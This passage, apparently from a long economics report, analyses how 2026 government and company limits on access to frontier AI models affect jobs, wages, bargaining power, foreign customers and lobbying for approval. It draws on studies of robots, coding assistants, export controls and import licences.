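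Acemoglu and colleagues compared firms in the same industry and region that started with similar size and productivity. Hours worked grew 10.9% more at firms that bought robots than at the others. To measure the effect on competitors, they calculated how much of each firm's sales came from product markets where robot buyers also sold. A firm lost about 2.5% of its employment when its competitors' use of robots was 10 percentage points higher.

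With larger firms given more weight, the robot buyers' own growth raised industry employment by 0.7% and the losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9%, for a net decline of 3.2%. This is the same pattern as in the four-firm example, although the calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

Firms choose whether to buy robots, so the buyers might have grown anyway. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, tried to correct for this using a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. In the raw data, firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their jobs by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while firms that never adopted them cut jobs by more than 20%. But the adopters were larger and more productive to begin with. Koch and colleagues therefore gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters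 and compared changes over time. They estimated that robots raised employment by about 10% and output by 20% to 25% within four years.

The Spanish firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs when robot users made half of their industry's sales. That is about 2% for every 10 percentage points of sales made by robot users, close to the French estimate. Firms without robots were also more likely to close. An earlier version of the study, *Robots and firms* (2019), attributed about a third of the productivity gain from robots to workers moving from firms without them to firms with them. Average productivity rose, but the workers who had to find new jobs bore some of the burden.

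Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, estimated that employment rose by 15% at US plants that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022, compared with similar plants in the same industry and labor market. But the plants without robots lost jobs to the adopters, and those losses are part of the 15% difference. Any comparison of approved and excluded firms in the same market will have this problem. In the four-firm example, the approved firms have 69% more hours than the excluded ones, although their own hours rose by only 12.5% and the industry's total hours fell.

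### Why AI access may not work like robots

The robot studies measured effects over four or five years, and a firm needs time to win customers and hire people to serve them. If prices and sales don't change at first, each approved firm in the four-firm example makes its usual 12 units in 360 hours instead of 480, and the excluded firms lose nothing. An approved firm may therefore need fewer people for the first few months and more later. Most of the 2026 access lists ended before the later stage could begin.

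Sales may also respond less than they did with robots. Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France that French firms surveyed in 2026 expected AI to raise their productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but did not expect to cut their selling prices significantly. If firms keep the savings as profit, they have less reason to grow, and customers have less reason to leave excluded firms. A firm could still win customers with a better product at the same price.

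A factory also owns the robots it buys, whereas an AI company or the government can withdraw a model in a day. A manager who saw Fable 5 disappear three days after its release would be unwise to lay people off because of a restricted model. Leaving a vacancy open for a few months is much easier to reverse than a layoff.

The excluded firms in 2026 had good public models, whereas many of the Spanish and French factories had no robots at all. The difference between approved and excluded firms should therefore be smaller than the difference between factories with and without robots.

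The effect on jobs also depends on what firms use AI for. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) studied French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and found that employment and sales rose afterward. Employment grew at firms that used AI for information security, for example, but fell at firms that used it for administrative processes. Glasswing's partners had to use Mythos for security, so the restriction may have led them to add staff, especially since people have to check and repair thousands of newly found flaws. An access list that allowed any use might reduce employment in accounting or customer service. The French adopters were already larger and more productive than other firms, so AI may not have caused all of their growth.

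### Young workers and generative AI

The clearest change in jobs since ChatGPT appeared is that employers hire fewer young people for work that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could help with and splits them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in the other three it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

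Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring, since layoffs and resignations did not rise. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people use it to help them do tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. When they adjusted for how many college graduates each occupation employs, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a relative decline in the main US household survey, but mostly because the number of young people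 in other jobs grew while the number in exposed jobs hardly changed.

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. But fewer permanent contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

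Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics (November 2026) reported that hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak overall.

Most of these results compare occupations, so they provide little evidence about the effects of access lists. Public models that can write code could reduce hiring of junior programmers at approved and excluded firms alike. A study of access lists would need to compare companies that have a tool with similar companies that don't have it yet.

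### Firms that got a coding assistant earlier

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) makes nearly that comparison. It studies 5,414 large companies that already stored their code on GitHub when GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to companies in January 2023. These companies employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38% of American programmers.

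At large companies, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to approve software purchases, usually at a contract review scheduled long in advance. Each company's first review after Copilot's launch was scheduled before Copilot existed, so its timing had little to do with the company's hiring plans. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies whose review was still to come.

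Reviewed companies hired 7.6% fewer technical workers than companies still waiting for review. Only about one in five reviewed companies had adopted Copilot because of the review. Assuming Copilot explains the whole difference, Raymond and Dillon estimate that these adopters hired 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, with a range from 61% fewer to 9% more. The 7.6% figure is more reliable, but it combines companies that adopted Copilot because of the review with companies that didn't.

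Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40% at companies that adopted AI because of the review. Hiring of experienced software engineers, and of junior staff in technical jobs with less coding, did not clearly change. Resignations and layoffs did not detectably rise. The average company, with 823 technical workers, would have hired about 16 fewer over the year, leaving its technical workforce only about 2% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

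Raymond and Dillon ruled out some other explanations. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring. Later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would also have reduced. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the result is unfavorable to Copilot.

The study also shows that a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters would be misleading. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at companies that eventually adopted Copilot fell by about 10% relative to those that never did, but their technical workforce grew by nearly 7%. Both figures mostly reflect a hiring boom at the adopters in 2021, before Copilot was available, so neither is good evidence that AI destroys or creates jobs.

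These findings fit the early stage of the four-firm example, in which a company needs fewer people and hasn't yet won enough new business to make up for it. The two groups of companies mostly weren't direct rivals, and the study doesn't measure sales. If the companies with Copilot took business from some of those still waiting for it, hiring in the industry fell by more than the comparison shows.

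Access to a restricted model should affect hiring much less than Copilot did, because for many companies the alternative to Copilot was no coding assistant at all. In Merali's office-work experiment, a year of progress in models had a tenth of the effect of having AI. If the same ratio holds for hiring, a company whose model is a year ahead would hire about 3% fewer technical workers than a similar excluded company. The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's study hired 55 a quarter, so the difference would be fewer than two people a quarter. With a four-month lead, it would be about one person every five months.

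That estimate could be too low if the restricted model can do a whole job that the public one can't, such as reviewing code without supervision. Between 2023 and mid-2025, Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, and today's models do far more on their own. But a company that expects to lose its advantage within weeks has little reason to change its hiring.

Some of the juniors that approved firms don't hire may find work at excluded firms, much as the outside security researchers Mosk followed moved to other companies' code. Excluded firms would benefit slightly from the larger pool of graduates, but only as long as they kept enough customers to need the staff.

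### How much of the gain reaches wages

An approved firm earns extra profit while its rivals lack the model, and its employees may get some of that profit. Economists call this rent sharing. A firm shares more when its staff are hard to replace, because losing an experienced engineer during a profitable project costs more than giving them a raise.

Patents are useful for measuring this because, like an approval list, they protect a firm from competition. Patrick Kline and colleagues (2019) compared American firms whose patent applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. They found that each 1% rise in output per worker from a patent raised wages by about 0.35%, a result Acemoglu and colleagues cite. The gains went mainly to existing employees who earned more than most of their coworkers. Pay for new hires did not rise.

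Robots had a much smaller effect on wages at French firms. Output per hour rose by about 9.5% at the firms that bought them, but hourly wages rose by only 0.9%, or roughly 0.1% for each 1% rise in output per hour. The wage gain disappeared when Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger firms more weight. A patent makes a firm's product more valuable without replacing the people who make it, whereas a robot does some of their work. A restricted AI model could act like either, depending on the job. It could give more bargaining power to a security engineer who finds twice as many flaws with Mythos, and less to a clerk whose reports it can write.

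With a 1% productivity gap, these two rates imply that employees of an approved firm earn between 0.1% and 0.35% more than similar employees of an excluded one. On a salary of $100,000, that is $100 to $350 a year, or about $25 to $90 over a three-month lead. If the firm can use the model to sell a service that no rival can offer, and the gap is 5%, the upper figure is about $1,750 a year. Companies rarely raise salaries for a gain that may vanish in weeks, so they would probably pay any share of it as a bonus.

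At excluded firms, lower profits leave less to share with workers, though most companies avoid cutting salaries and would more likely give smaller raises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI had so far affected the number of young people in exposed jobs rather than their base pay. Their measure leaves out bonuses and stock, where workers' share of temporary profits would probably appear.

A shortage of vacancies can also affect pay. Raymond and Dillon point out that as more companies slow their hiring, employed programmers get fewer outside offers, which weakens their position when they ask for a raise. This could hold down pay at both approved and excluded firms. A short list of approved firms would have little effect on the number of vacancies unless those firms made up most of the employers in a specialized field or a particular city.

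### Whether skilled workers follow the better tools

An excluded firm may worry more about losing its best people to employers with better models than about the wage gap. A gap of a few hundred dollars a year is unlikely to make anyone change jobs. Experience with the newest model might be worth more to workers because it could help them get their next job, but it loses most of that value once everyone can use the model.

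Raymond and Dillon provide some indirect evidence. About a year after the contract review, newly hired experienced software engineers had 1.3 more years of experience than they would otherwise have had, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. The companies may have become choosier, or good candidates may have preferred companies with Copilot. But the companies hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, so they don't seem to have rushed to poach staff from firms without the tool.

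Security work may be the exception. A specialist who wants to use the least restricted models has to join an organization that Anthropic or OpenAI has approved, and this restriction has lasted much longer than those on general models. Large technology companies could already outbid a medium-sized manufacturer for these specialists, and access to Mythos gives them another advantage. The manufacturer can reduce that advantage by applying for one of the verification programs or by hiring an approved security company.

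### Foreign employees

The June 12 export-control letter could have divided workers within a company by nationality, since it covered foreign staff even inside the United States. US export rules can treat giving a foreign person access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is. The rules normally don't count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so if the letter followed that definition, it applied mainly to employees on temporary visas and staff abroad.

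Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, foreign employees lost no more than their American colleagues. If only foreign staff had lost access, the cost would have depended on how much time the better model saves. The generous figures in the earlier productivity estimate imply a 6% saving, worth $9,000 a year to the employer of a programmer who earns $150,000. With a four-month gap between models at Merali's rate, the saving is worth about $1,600.

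The employer could move the foreign programmer to work that doesn't need the model, accept the loss, or hire an American next time. The change in hiring could do the most lasting damage. A new employee usually stays for years, and a company can't know whether the government will impose another such rule in that time, so it might turn down a good foreign candidate because of a restriction that never comes.

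Commerce's later exemption for trusted partners' foreign employees made access to Mythos 5 depend on the employer. A Canadian engineer at an approved company could use the model but would lose access by moving to an excluded one, even for the same job. Work visas such as the H-1B already make it harder for foreign staff to change jobs, and a rule like this gives them another reason to stay. It also helps approved firms recruit foreign specialists and makes it slightly easier to hold down their pay.

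According to Mayer Brown, a broad reading of the June 12 letter would require licenses even for foreign employees who build or maintain a company's AI systems, in or outside the United States. An American company with programmers in India would then have to give them a worse model than its home staff. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot had shifted hiring from companies' home countries toward India. If anything, hiring in India slowed slightly more, perhaps because companies send routine programming there and AI does that well. Keeping the best model from Indian offices would add to the pressure on those jobs. American programmers might gain fewer jobs than India lost, since they would need fewer hours to do the same work.

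## Bargaining power among AI companies, approved customers and excluded ones

A government list of approved firms affects what those firms pay for a model, not only who gets it. Approved firms gain bargaining power over their own customers and suppliers. They probably gain it over the AI company too, because the company can't threaten to give their place to a competitor. The AI company can charge each approved firm more, but with so few customers it probably earns less in total. An excluded firm loses less if the models it can still get are nearly as good. No researcher seems to have seen the contracts that approved firms signed, so most of these conclusions come from bargaining theory, and the rest come from older export controls and data on which models people use.

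### How outside options set the price

A negotiated price depends on what each side would get without a deal. The usual assumption is that the two sides split equally whatever they gain over their outside options. For an AI company and one customer, this gives

fee = *c* + ½ × (*V* − *O* − *c*)

*V* is the customer's profit with the model, before paying the fee, and *O* is its profit without the model. The lowest fee the AI company would accept is *c*, the cost of running the model for this customer plus what the same computing power would earn from someone else.

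In the four-firm example, suppose two firms already have the restricted model. The third would earn 64 without it and 256 with it, a gain of 192. If serving the third firm costs the AI company nothing, the firm pays half the gain, or 96. If the AI company is short of computing power and could earn 40 by selling the same capacity to someone else, the fee rises to 40 + ½ × (192 − 40) = 116.

Suppose the third firm could instead use an open-weight model that lowers its unit cost from 40 to 35. Without the restricted model, it would then sell 12 units at a price of 47 and earn 144. Its gain from access falls from 192 to 112, and its fee falls from 96 to 56. The firm pays 40 less even if it never runs the open-weight model, because the AI company knows that it could.

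Switching costs reduce that saving. If the firm must spend 40 to adapt its software to the open-weight model, its outside profit is 104 and its fee is 76, which halves the saving. Switching is cheaper when the firm can use a model that others have already adapted. Xu and colleagues note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of the Qwen open-weight models alone in August.

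The split need not be equal, since a side that can easily wait usually gets more than half. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models an AI company that negotiates separately with several competing firms, and lets its share of the gain take any value. The split also depends on how the company charges. A fee per token raises a firm's cost for every unit it sells, so the firm loses sales to its rivals on top of paying the fee. With four firms selling nearly identical products, Tsoy's formulas imply that each dollar of token fees above the cost of running the model reduces a firm's profit by about $1.60. With equal bargaining power, the AI company then collects about 31% of the gain instead of 50%. This approximation holds only if the model lowers costs slightly.

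Most small customers pay the list price without negotiating, but when an AI company sets that price, it still has to consider what its customers could use instead.

### What a list does to each side

Suppose that officials choose the approved firms, and the AI company then negotiates a fixed fee with each one. The results below assume that serving these firms costs nothing and that the AI company and each firm split the gain from their deal equally.

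| Approved firms | Gain from access | Fee each firm pays | AI company's total | Approved firm's profit after the fee | Excluded firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 128 | 128 | 272 | 100 |
| 2 | 224 | 112 | 224 | 212 | 64 |
| 3 | 192 | 96 | 288 | 160 | 36 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 320 | 116 | – |

Approving only two of the four firms raises the fee each pays by 40%, from 80 to 112, but cuts the AI company's income by 30%, from 320 to 224. The two approved firms keep 212 each, up from 144 before the model existed. If all four firms had the model, each would keep only 116, less than before it existed, because the gains would go to their customers and the AI company.

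An AI company has more bargaining power when it picks its own partners than when officials pick them. If it has two places to fill, it can threaten to give a candidate's place to a competitor. The candidate might then pay as much as 260, the amount it would bid in an auction for one of two places. When officials choose the firms, the AI company can't make that threat, so it gets about 112 and the approved firm keeps the difference.

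Anthropic doesn't seem to have used this power in April, when it chose Glasswing's members itself. It priced Mythos Preview at five times the rate for Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, but it also gave the partners large usage credits. Demand for places was strong. Within days, the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how it could join, according to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026).

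Approved firms also gain power over the companies that buy from them. Suppose a bank values an approved firm's security test at 100 and an excluded firm's at 70, and either test costs 50 to carry out. Competition among the excluded firms lowers their price to 50, so the bank can gain 20 by hiring one of them. Hiring the approved firm creates an additional gain of 30, and if the two split it evenly, the approved firm can charge 65.

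Suppliers lose power in a similar way. If a contractor needs at least 40 for a job that would cost a firm 100 to do itself, they might split the difference at 70. If the restricted model cuts the firm's own cost to 60, the same split lowers the price to 50, even if the contractor still does all the work. Few firms could renegotiate much in a 13-day preview, though, because business contracts often run for a year or more. A firm whose contracts come up for renewal during its lead could keep the better terms long after everyone has the model.

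### Whether scarcity helps AI companies

Views differ on whether restricted access helps the companies that make the models. The April article that reported the lender's reaction argues that it does. A restricted model is harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on its answers. A company short of computing power can add customers only as fast as it has capacity for them. Applications such as Cursor, which let customers switch between models, can't build on a model they can't get, so customers who want the newest model may move to the AI company's own tools, where switching to a competitor is harder.

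Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued the opposite in June, after the government had stepped in. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball says that AI companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its general release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay uses up part of that time. Ball adds that companies are building data centers assuming they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve 100 approved firms. Ball had an interest in the question because he had announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

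Ball's point about delay is weaker for short previews. A 13-day delay removes about 7% of a six-month period in which a model earns a premium, but only if competitors catch up on the same date regardless. If the government delays every American flagship equally, the six months may just start and end later. OpenAI could also use its chips to sell GPT-5.5 during the preview, so it lost only the difference between what customers would pay for the two models. But Chinese companies don't have to wait for an American review, which makes long delays more expensive. Ball's point about data centers is stronger, because a company that could never sell its best model widely would have trouble paying for the next one.

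The two views are partly about different restrictions. In April, Anthropic chose its customers and could end the restriction whenever it liked. In June, the government chose the customers and decided when the restriction would end, so the companies had the disadvantages of a small market without the power to make customers compete against each other.

A short list of approved customers may also weaken an AI company's incentive to make its AI safer. In Tsoy's model, safer AI is worth more to every firm that uses it, and the AI company receives part of that value through its fees, so serving more firms gives it more reason to invest in safety. Tsoy's model covers everyday mistakes, such as bad advice to a customer, but not catastrophic risks.

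### What the June controls cost Anthropic

The best estimate of the damage to Anthropic is a forecast, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compared predictions made before and after the June 12 letter. Expected annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, mainly because Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models that the letter didn't cover.

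The letter had more effect on the forecast for Anthropic's stock market listing. The low-end estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the estimated chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After Commerce lifted the controls, the low-end estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the date FutureSearch had considered most likely. FutureSearch expected some of the risk to remain, because investors now knew the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

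Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of the same risk, that similar controls could return and damage its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also warned of possible "material revenue losses" from events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department named it a supply-chain risk. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the losses were.

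### Turning to open-weight and Chinese models

The leading American models were already losing market share, at least on OpenRouter. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its traffic in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Use of those companies' models still nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but total traffic grew almost eightfold.

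It isn't clear how much of this shift, if any, came from the June shutdown. Price is an obvious reason for it. One developer put the cost of an hour of AI-assisted coding at about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and reportedly saved several million dollars. OpenRouter's customers can change models far more easily than a large company that has built its systems around one supplier, so the data probably overstate how quickly businesses in general would switch.

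Kimi K3, the Chinese model released in July, illustrates the strengths and limits of an outside option. Its price per token was 70% below Fable 5's, but it used more tokens, so running the same set of tests cost only 57% less. It also produced text at less than half Fable 5's speed. Within days, its developer, Moonshot, stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power for them.

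Moonshot's shortage would matter most after a shutdown. A single firm that loses its model can switch to another, but if thousands switch on the same day, some will find no capacity. Open weights help because any cloud company with enough chips can run the model, but those chips may also be in use.

Many firms also can't easily use a Chinese model. Banks, hospitals and law firms need a supplier that guarantees how it handles data and accepts legal responsibility, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A firm can keep its data out of China by running the weights on its own servers, but then it has to find any flaws in the model on its own. Australia has banned DeepSeek from its federal government's systems, and the Czech government has a similar restriction. A bill to keep such models out of US federal agencies had not passed by August.

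A software startup therefore has a much better outside option than a bank of the same size. If both are left off an approved list, the bank has more reason to accept American AI companies' terms, since it can't credibly threaten to switch to a Chinese model.

### Customers outside the United States

The June shutdown lasted longer for foreign customers than for some American ones. The June 12 letter cut off security teams in allied countries along with everyone else, as Chatham House notes. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The June 26 exemption covered only about 100 American companies and agencies, according to Evans (2026). Foreign organizations had to wait until the controls ended four days later.

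If a foreign firm expects a 10% chance each year of losing a model for 18 days, its expected loss is about 0.5% of the model's annual benefit (0.10 × 18 ÷ 365). Keeping a replacement ready all year could easily cost more than that. A firm that has paid for a replacement can also leave its original supplier more easily, so the threat of a shutdown weakens an American AI company's bargaining position with foreign customers even in years when none occurs.

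Allied governments had little bargaining power either. In September, the White House told American AI companies to stop sharing their newest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted the UK AI Security Institute's access to Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed the decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

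Foreign customers may respond by turning to Chinese models, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Many countries already prefer open models because they are cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs. Fortune (2026) expected some foreign customers to look for homegrown models after the shutdown, but wrote that Europe had "no real answer" of its own. If a European bank can't use Chinese models, its main alternative to one American supplier is another American supplier, and the US government can restrict both.

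### What earlier export controls cost sellers

Older export controls show what can happen to the sellers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies American companies whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had put on its restricted lists. It compares them with companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to China, but not to the listed firms.

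The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% within 20 days of the announcement, cutting their market value by an average of $857 million each, or about $130 billion across all 156 companies. Over the three years after the controls, their revenue was 8.6% lower and their employment 6.6% lower than they would otherwise have been. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Investment did not fall significantly, but banks lent these companies less and charged them more.

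The suppliers did not replace their lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed themselves. The restricted Chinese firms found new suppliers in China, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold them more chipmaking machines until its own government restricted those exports several years later.

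An AI company's losses could be larger or smaller than those of the older suppliers. Customers can change AI models faster than chipmaking equipment, so an AI company could lose its foreign customers sooner. But an AI company that is short of computing power can sell the freed capacity to other customers, while the older suppliers mostly failed to find other buyers for their products. The controls of June 2026 also lasted only 18 days, while many of the Chinese firms stayed on the lists for years.

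The most worrying parallel is that American suppliers gave up customers they were still allowed to serve. Anthropic did the same on a larger scale when it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. If such controls became common, AI companies might stop offering their newest models in some countries even without an order.

### Several suppliers and better contracts

Customers can protect themselves by using more than one AI company. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June, according to Fortune (2026), and said it would no longer depend on a single provider. Besides wanting continuity, it had also quarreled with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

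A second supplier can pay for itself even if no shutdown occurs. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on AI, and keeping its software compatible with a second supplier costs $200,000. If the ability to leave gets it a 10% discount from the first supplier, the discount covers that cost and the company is protected against a shutdown for free. A small startup that pays the list price gets no such discount, so the protection alone has to justify the cost.

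The law firm HSF Kramer also advised customers to review their contracts with AI suppliers and plan for the sudden loss of a model. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, suggested that companies check how deeply they had built the models into their own systems and whether they needed to know the nationality of the employees who used them.

A contract cannot oblige an AI company to break an export-control order, but a customer can ask the company to keep an older model running as a substitute, refund prepaid fees, and waive minimum-spending commitments while the model the customer paid for is unavailable. Large customers are more likely to get such terms in writing, because losing one would hurt the AI company.

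### The government's own leverage

The government gains bargaining power over AI companies by making it worse for them to refuse. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request about Mythos that no law required it to follow, but doing so would have further damaged its poor relationship with the administration. After the June 12 letter, AI companies also had to consider the much worse outcome of sudden controls. HSF Kramer concluded that this threat makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary review.

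A rough calculation helps explain why OpenAI might have agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. By agreeing, it lost 13 days of general sales. If it had refused, it might have received an order like Anthropic's, which FutureSearch then expected to last until about July 9, or 27 days in total. If each lost day cost the same in both cases, refusing made sense only if the chance of an order was below 13 ÷ 27, or about 48%. OpenAI didn't know how long either restriction would last, and an order might also have hurt its standing with investors and federal agencies, so it had reason to agree even at a lower risk.

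Anthropic gave up more to get its models back, including a share of its computing power. HSF Kramer saw this as evidence that cooperation may work faster than a lawsuit. Such concessions can also give the government things it would otherwise have to buy or ask Congress to require.

Firms that want approval have even less power, because they can't appeal and don't know the criteria. In the example, a place on a list of two is worth 224 or more to a firm, but the firm can't legally pay officials for it. It can lobby, or avoid criticizing the administration. The possibility of removal can influence a firm after approval, even if officials never mention it. If they removed one of the two approved firms, its profit before fees would fall from 324 to 100, and the loss would be larger if it had reorganized its work around the model.

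The government's leverage is limited because it also loses if foreign customers turn to Chinese suppliers. AI companies can use that argument against long restrictions, and it may have helped end the June controls. Open-weight models also weaken the government's position, since officials can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. If every excluded firm in the example could use an open-weight model to cut its unit cost to 35, the second place on the list would be worth 112 instead of 224, and officials could ask for correspondingly less in return.

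## Who gets approved, and what other rules would do

The choice of which firms get access can cost the economy more than the limit on how many get it. When officials hand out something valuable without published rules, companies spend money competing for it, and the winners may not be the firms that would use it best. A restriction can still be worth this cost if it prevents enough damage from hacking. Other rules could keep much of the security benefit with less economic harm, but each has problems.

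### Spending to get on the list

*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (Krueger, 1974) describes how firms compete for import licenses. A license lets its holder buy goods abroad and sell them at home for much more, because the quota keeps them scarce. Firms therefore spend time and money trying to get licenses, and this spending produces nothing for anyone else. Economists call it rent seeking. Gordon Tullock had earlier made a similar point about the social cost of transferring wealth, which he recounts in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003).

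The form the waste takes depends on how officials allocate the licenses. If they allocate by factory capacity, firms expand factories that are already partly idle. If they divide licenses among all applicants, too many small importers enter the business. If they decide case by case, firms travel to the capital, move their offices there, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes. Krueger argued that even bribes waste resources, because they lead people to spend years competing for government jobs. As far as outsiders can tell, officials compiled the AI list of June 2026 case by case.

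A firm won't knowingly pay more for a license than it is worth, so the license's value limits this spending. Krueger estimated that value for Turkey in 1968 from a sample of imports. After allowing for a normal wholesale markup, the licenses were worth more than two and a half times the goods' cost at the border. Imports were 6% of national income, so the licenses were worth about 15% of it. For India in 1964, Krueger put all such rents at 7.3% of national income, and Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* puts the share from import restrictions alone at 5.1%.

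These figures are only an upper bound on what firms spent, though they are often misread as the actual amount. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) makes this point but mistakenly gives the Indian figure as Turkey's. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, arrived at 30% to 45% of India's national product by assuming that firms spent the full value of the rents to get them.

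The four-firm example gives a sense of how much of the value firms might spend. Suppose that officials have one place to give, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of everything the four firms spend on lobbying. The winner would earn 400 and each loser 100, so the place is worth 300. In a contest of this kind, each of *n* identical firms spends

spending per firm = value of the place × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

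With four firms, each would spend 300 × 3/16, or about 56, on lobbying, for a total of 225. Giving one firm the model raises total surplus by only 222, so the lobbying would use up the whole gain. After lobbying costs, the firms would earn 119 on average, less than the 144 each earned before the model existed. If the model cuts costs by only 1%, the firms still spend more on lobbying in total (7.3) than giving one firm the model adds to total surplus (5.9).

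Little money is at stake in a short preview, however. With a 1% productivity gap, the earlier estimate of the profit difference between approved and excluded firms was about 1.5% of sales. For a company with $1 billion in sales, that is $15 million a year but only about $530,000 over 13 days. Heavy lobbying would make sense only if approval lasted much longer or covered every new release.

Some of firms' spending to win approval may be useful. If officials approved only firms with good security, firms would compete by improving their security, which would also protect their customers.

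### What is secret

Trusted-partner status still had no established criteria in October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Stan reported that the White House was also still keeping its framework secret, even though more than 25 groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked for it in September.

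The names of OpenAI's 20 or so customers for the GPT-5.6 preview are also unpublished, and there is no public record of who asked for a place or who was refused. Outsiders therefore can't compare the approved firms with the rejected ones, which is how researchers would normally test for favoritism.

The Information reported that companies are eager to be approved, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of them won approval through lobbying, donations or personal connections.

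Critics worry mostly about possible abuses. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee before an election but not the Democratic one, or hold back one AI company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in June that party politics would not affect access much, but that officials would use access as leverage for other things. That would be hard to detect, because a firm that changed its behavior to keep its access would have no reason to say so.

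### When the wrong firms get the permits

The best evidence on how much it matters which firms are approved comes from Chinese textiles. Until 2005, the United States, the European Union and Canada set quotas on imports of many Chinese textiles and clothes, and the Chinese government decided which of its firms could export them. Officially, it gave licenses to firms that had exported successfully before, but political connections also counted, at least in the 1980s. Firms run by people linked to the army received quotas in return for supporting the government, and they got more in 1989 after the army backed the state during the Tiananmen crisis.

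Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, studied the end of the quotas on January 1, 2005 by comparing exports of the same products to different markets. Men's cotton pajamas, for example, had needed a license for the United States but not for the European Union. In 2005, exports to the markets that had just dropped their quotas rose by 119%, while exports to markets that already had none rose by 29%.

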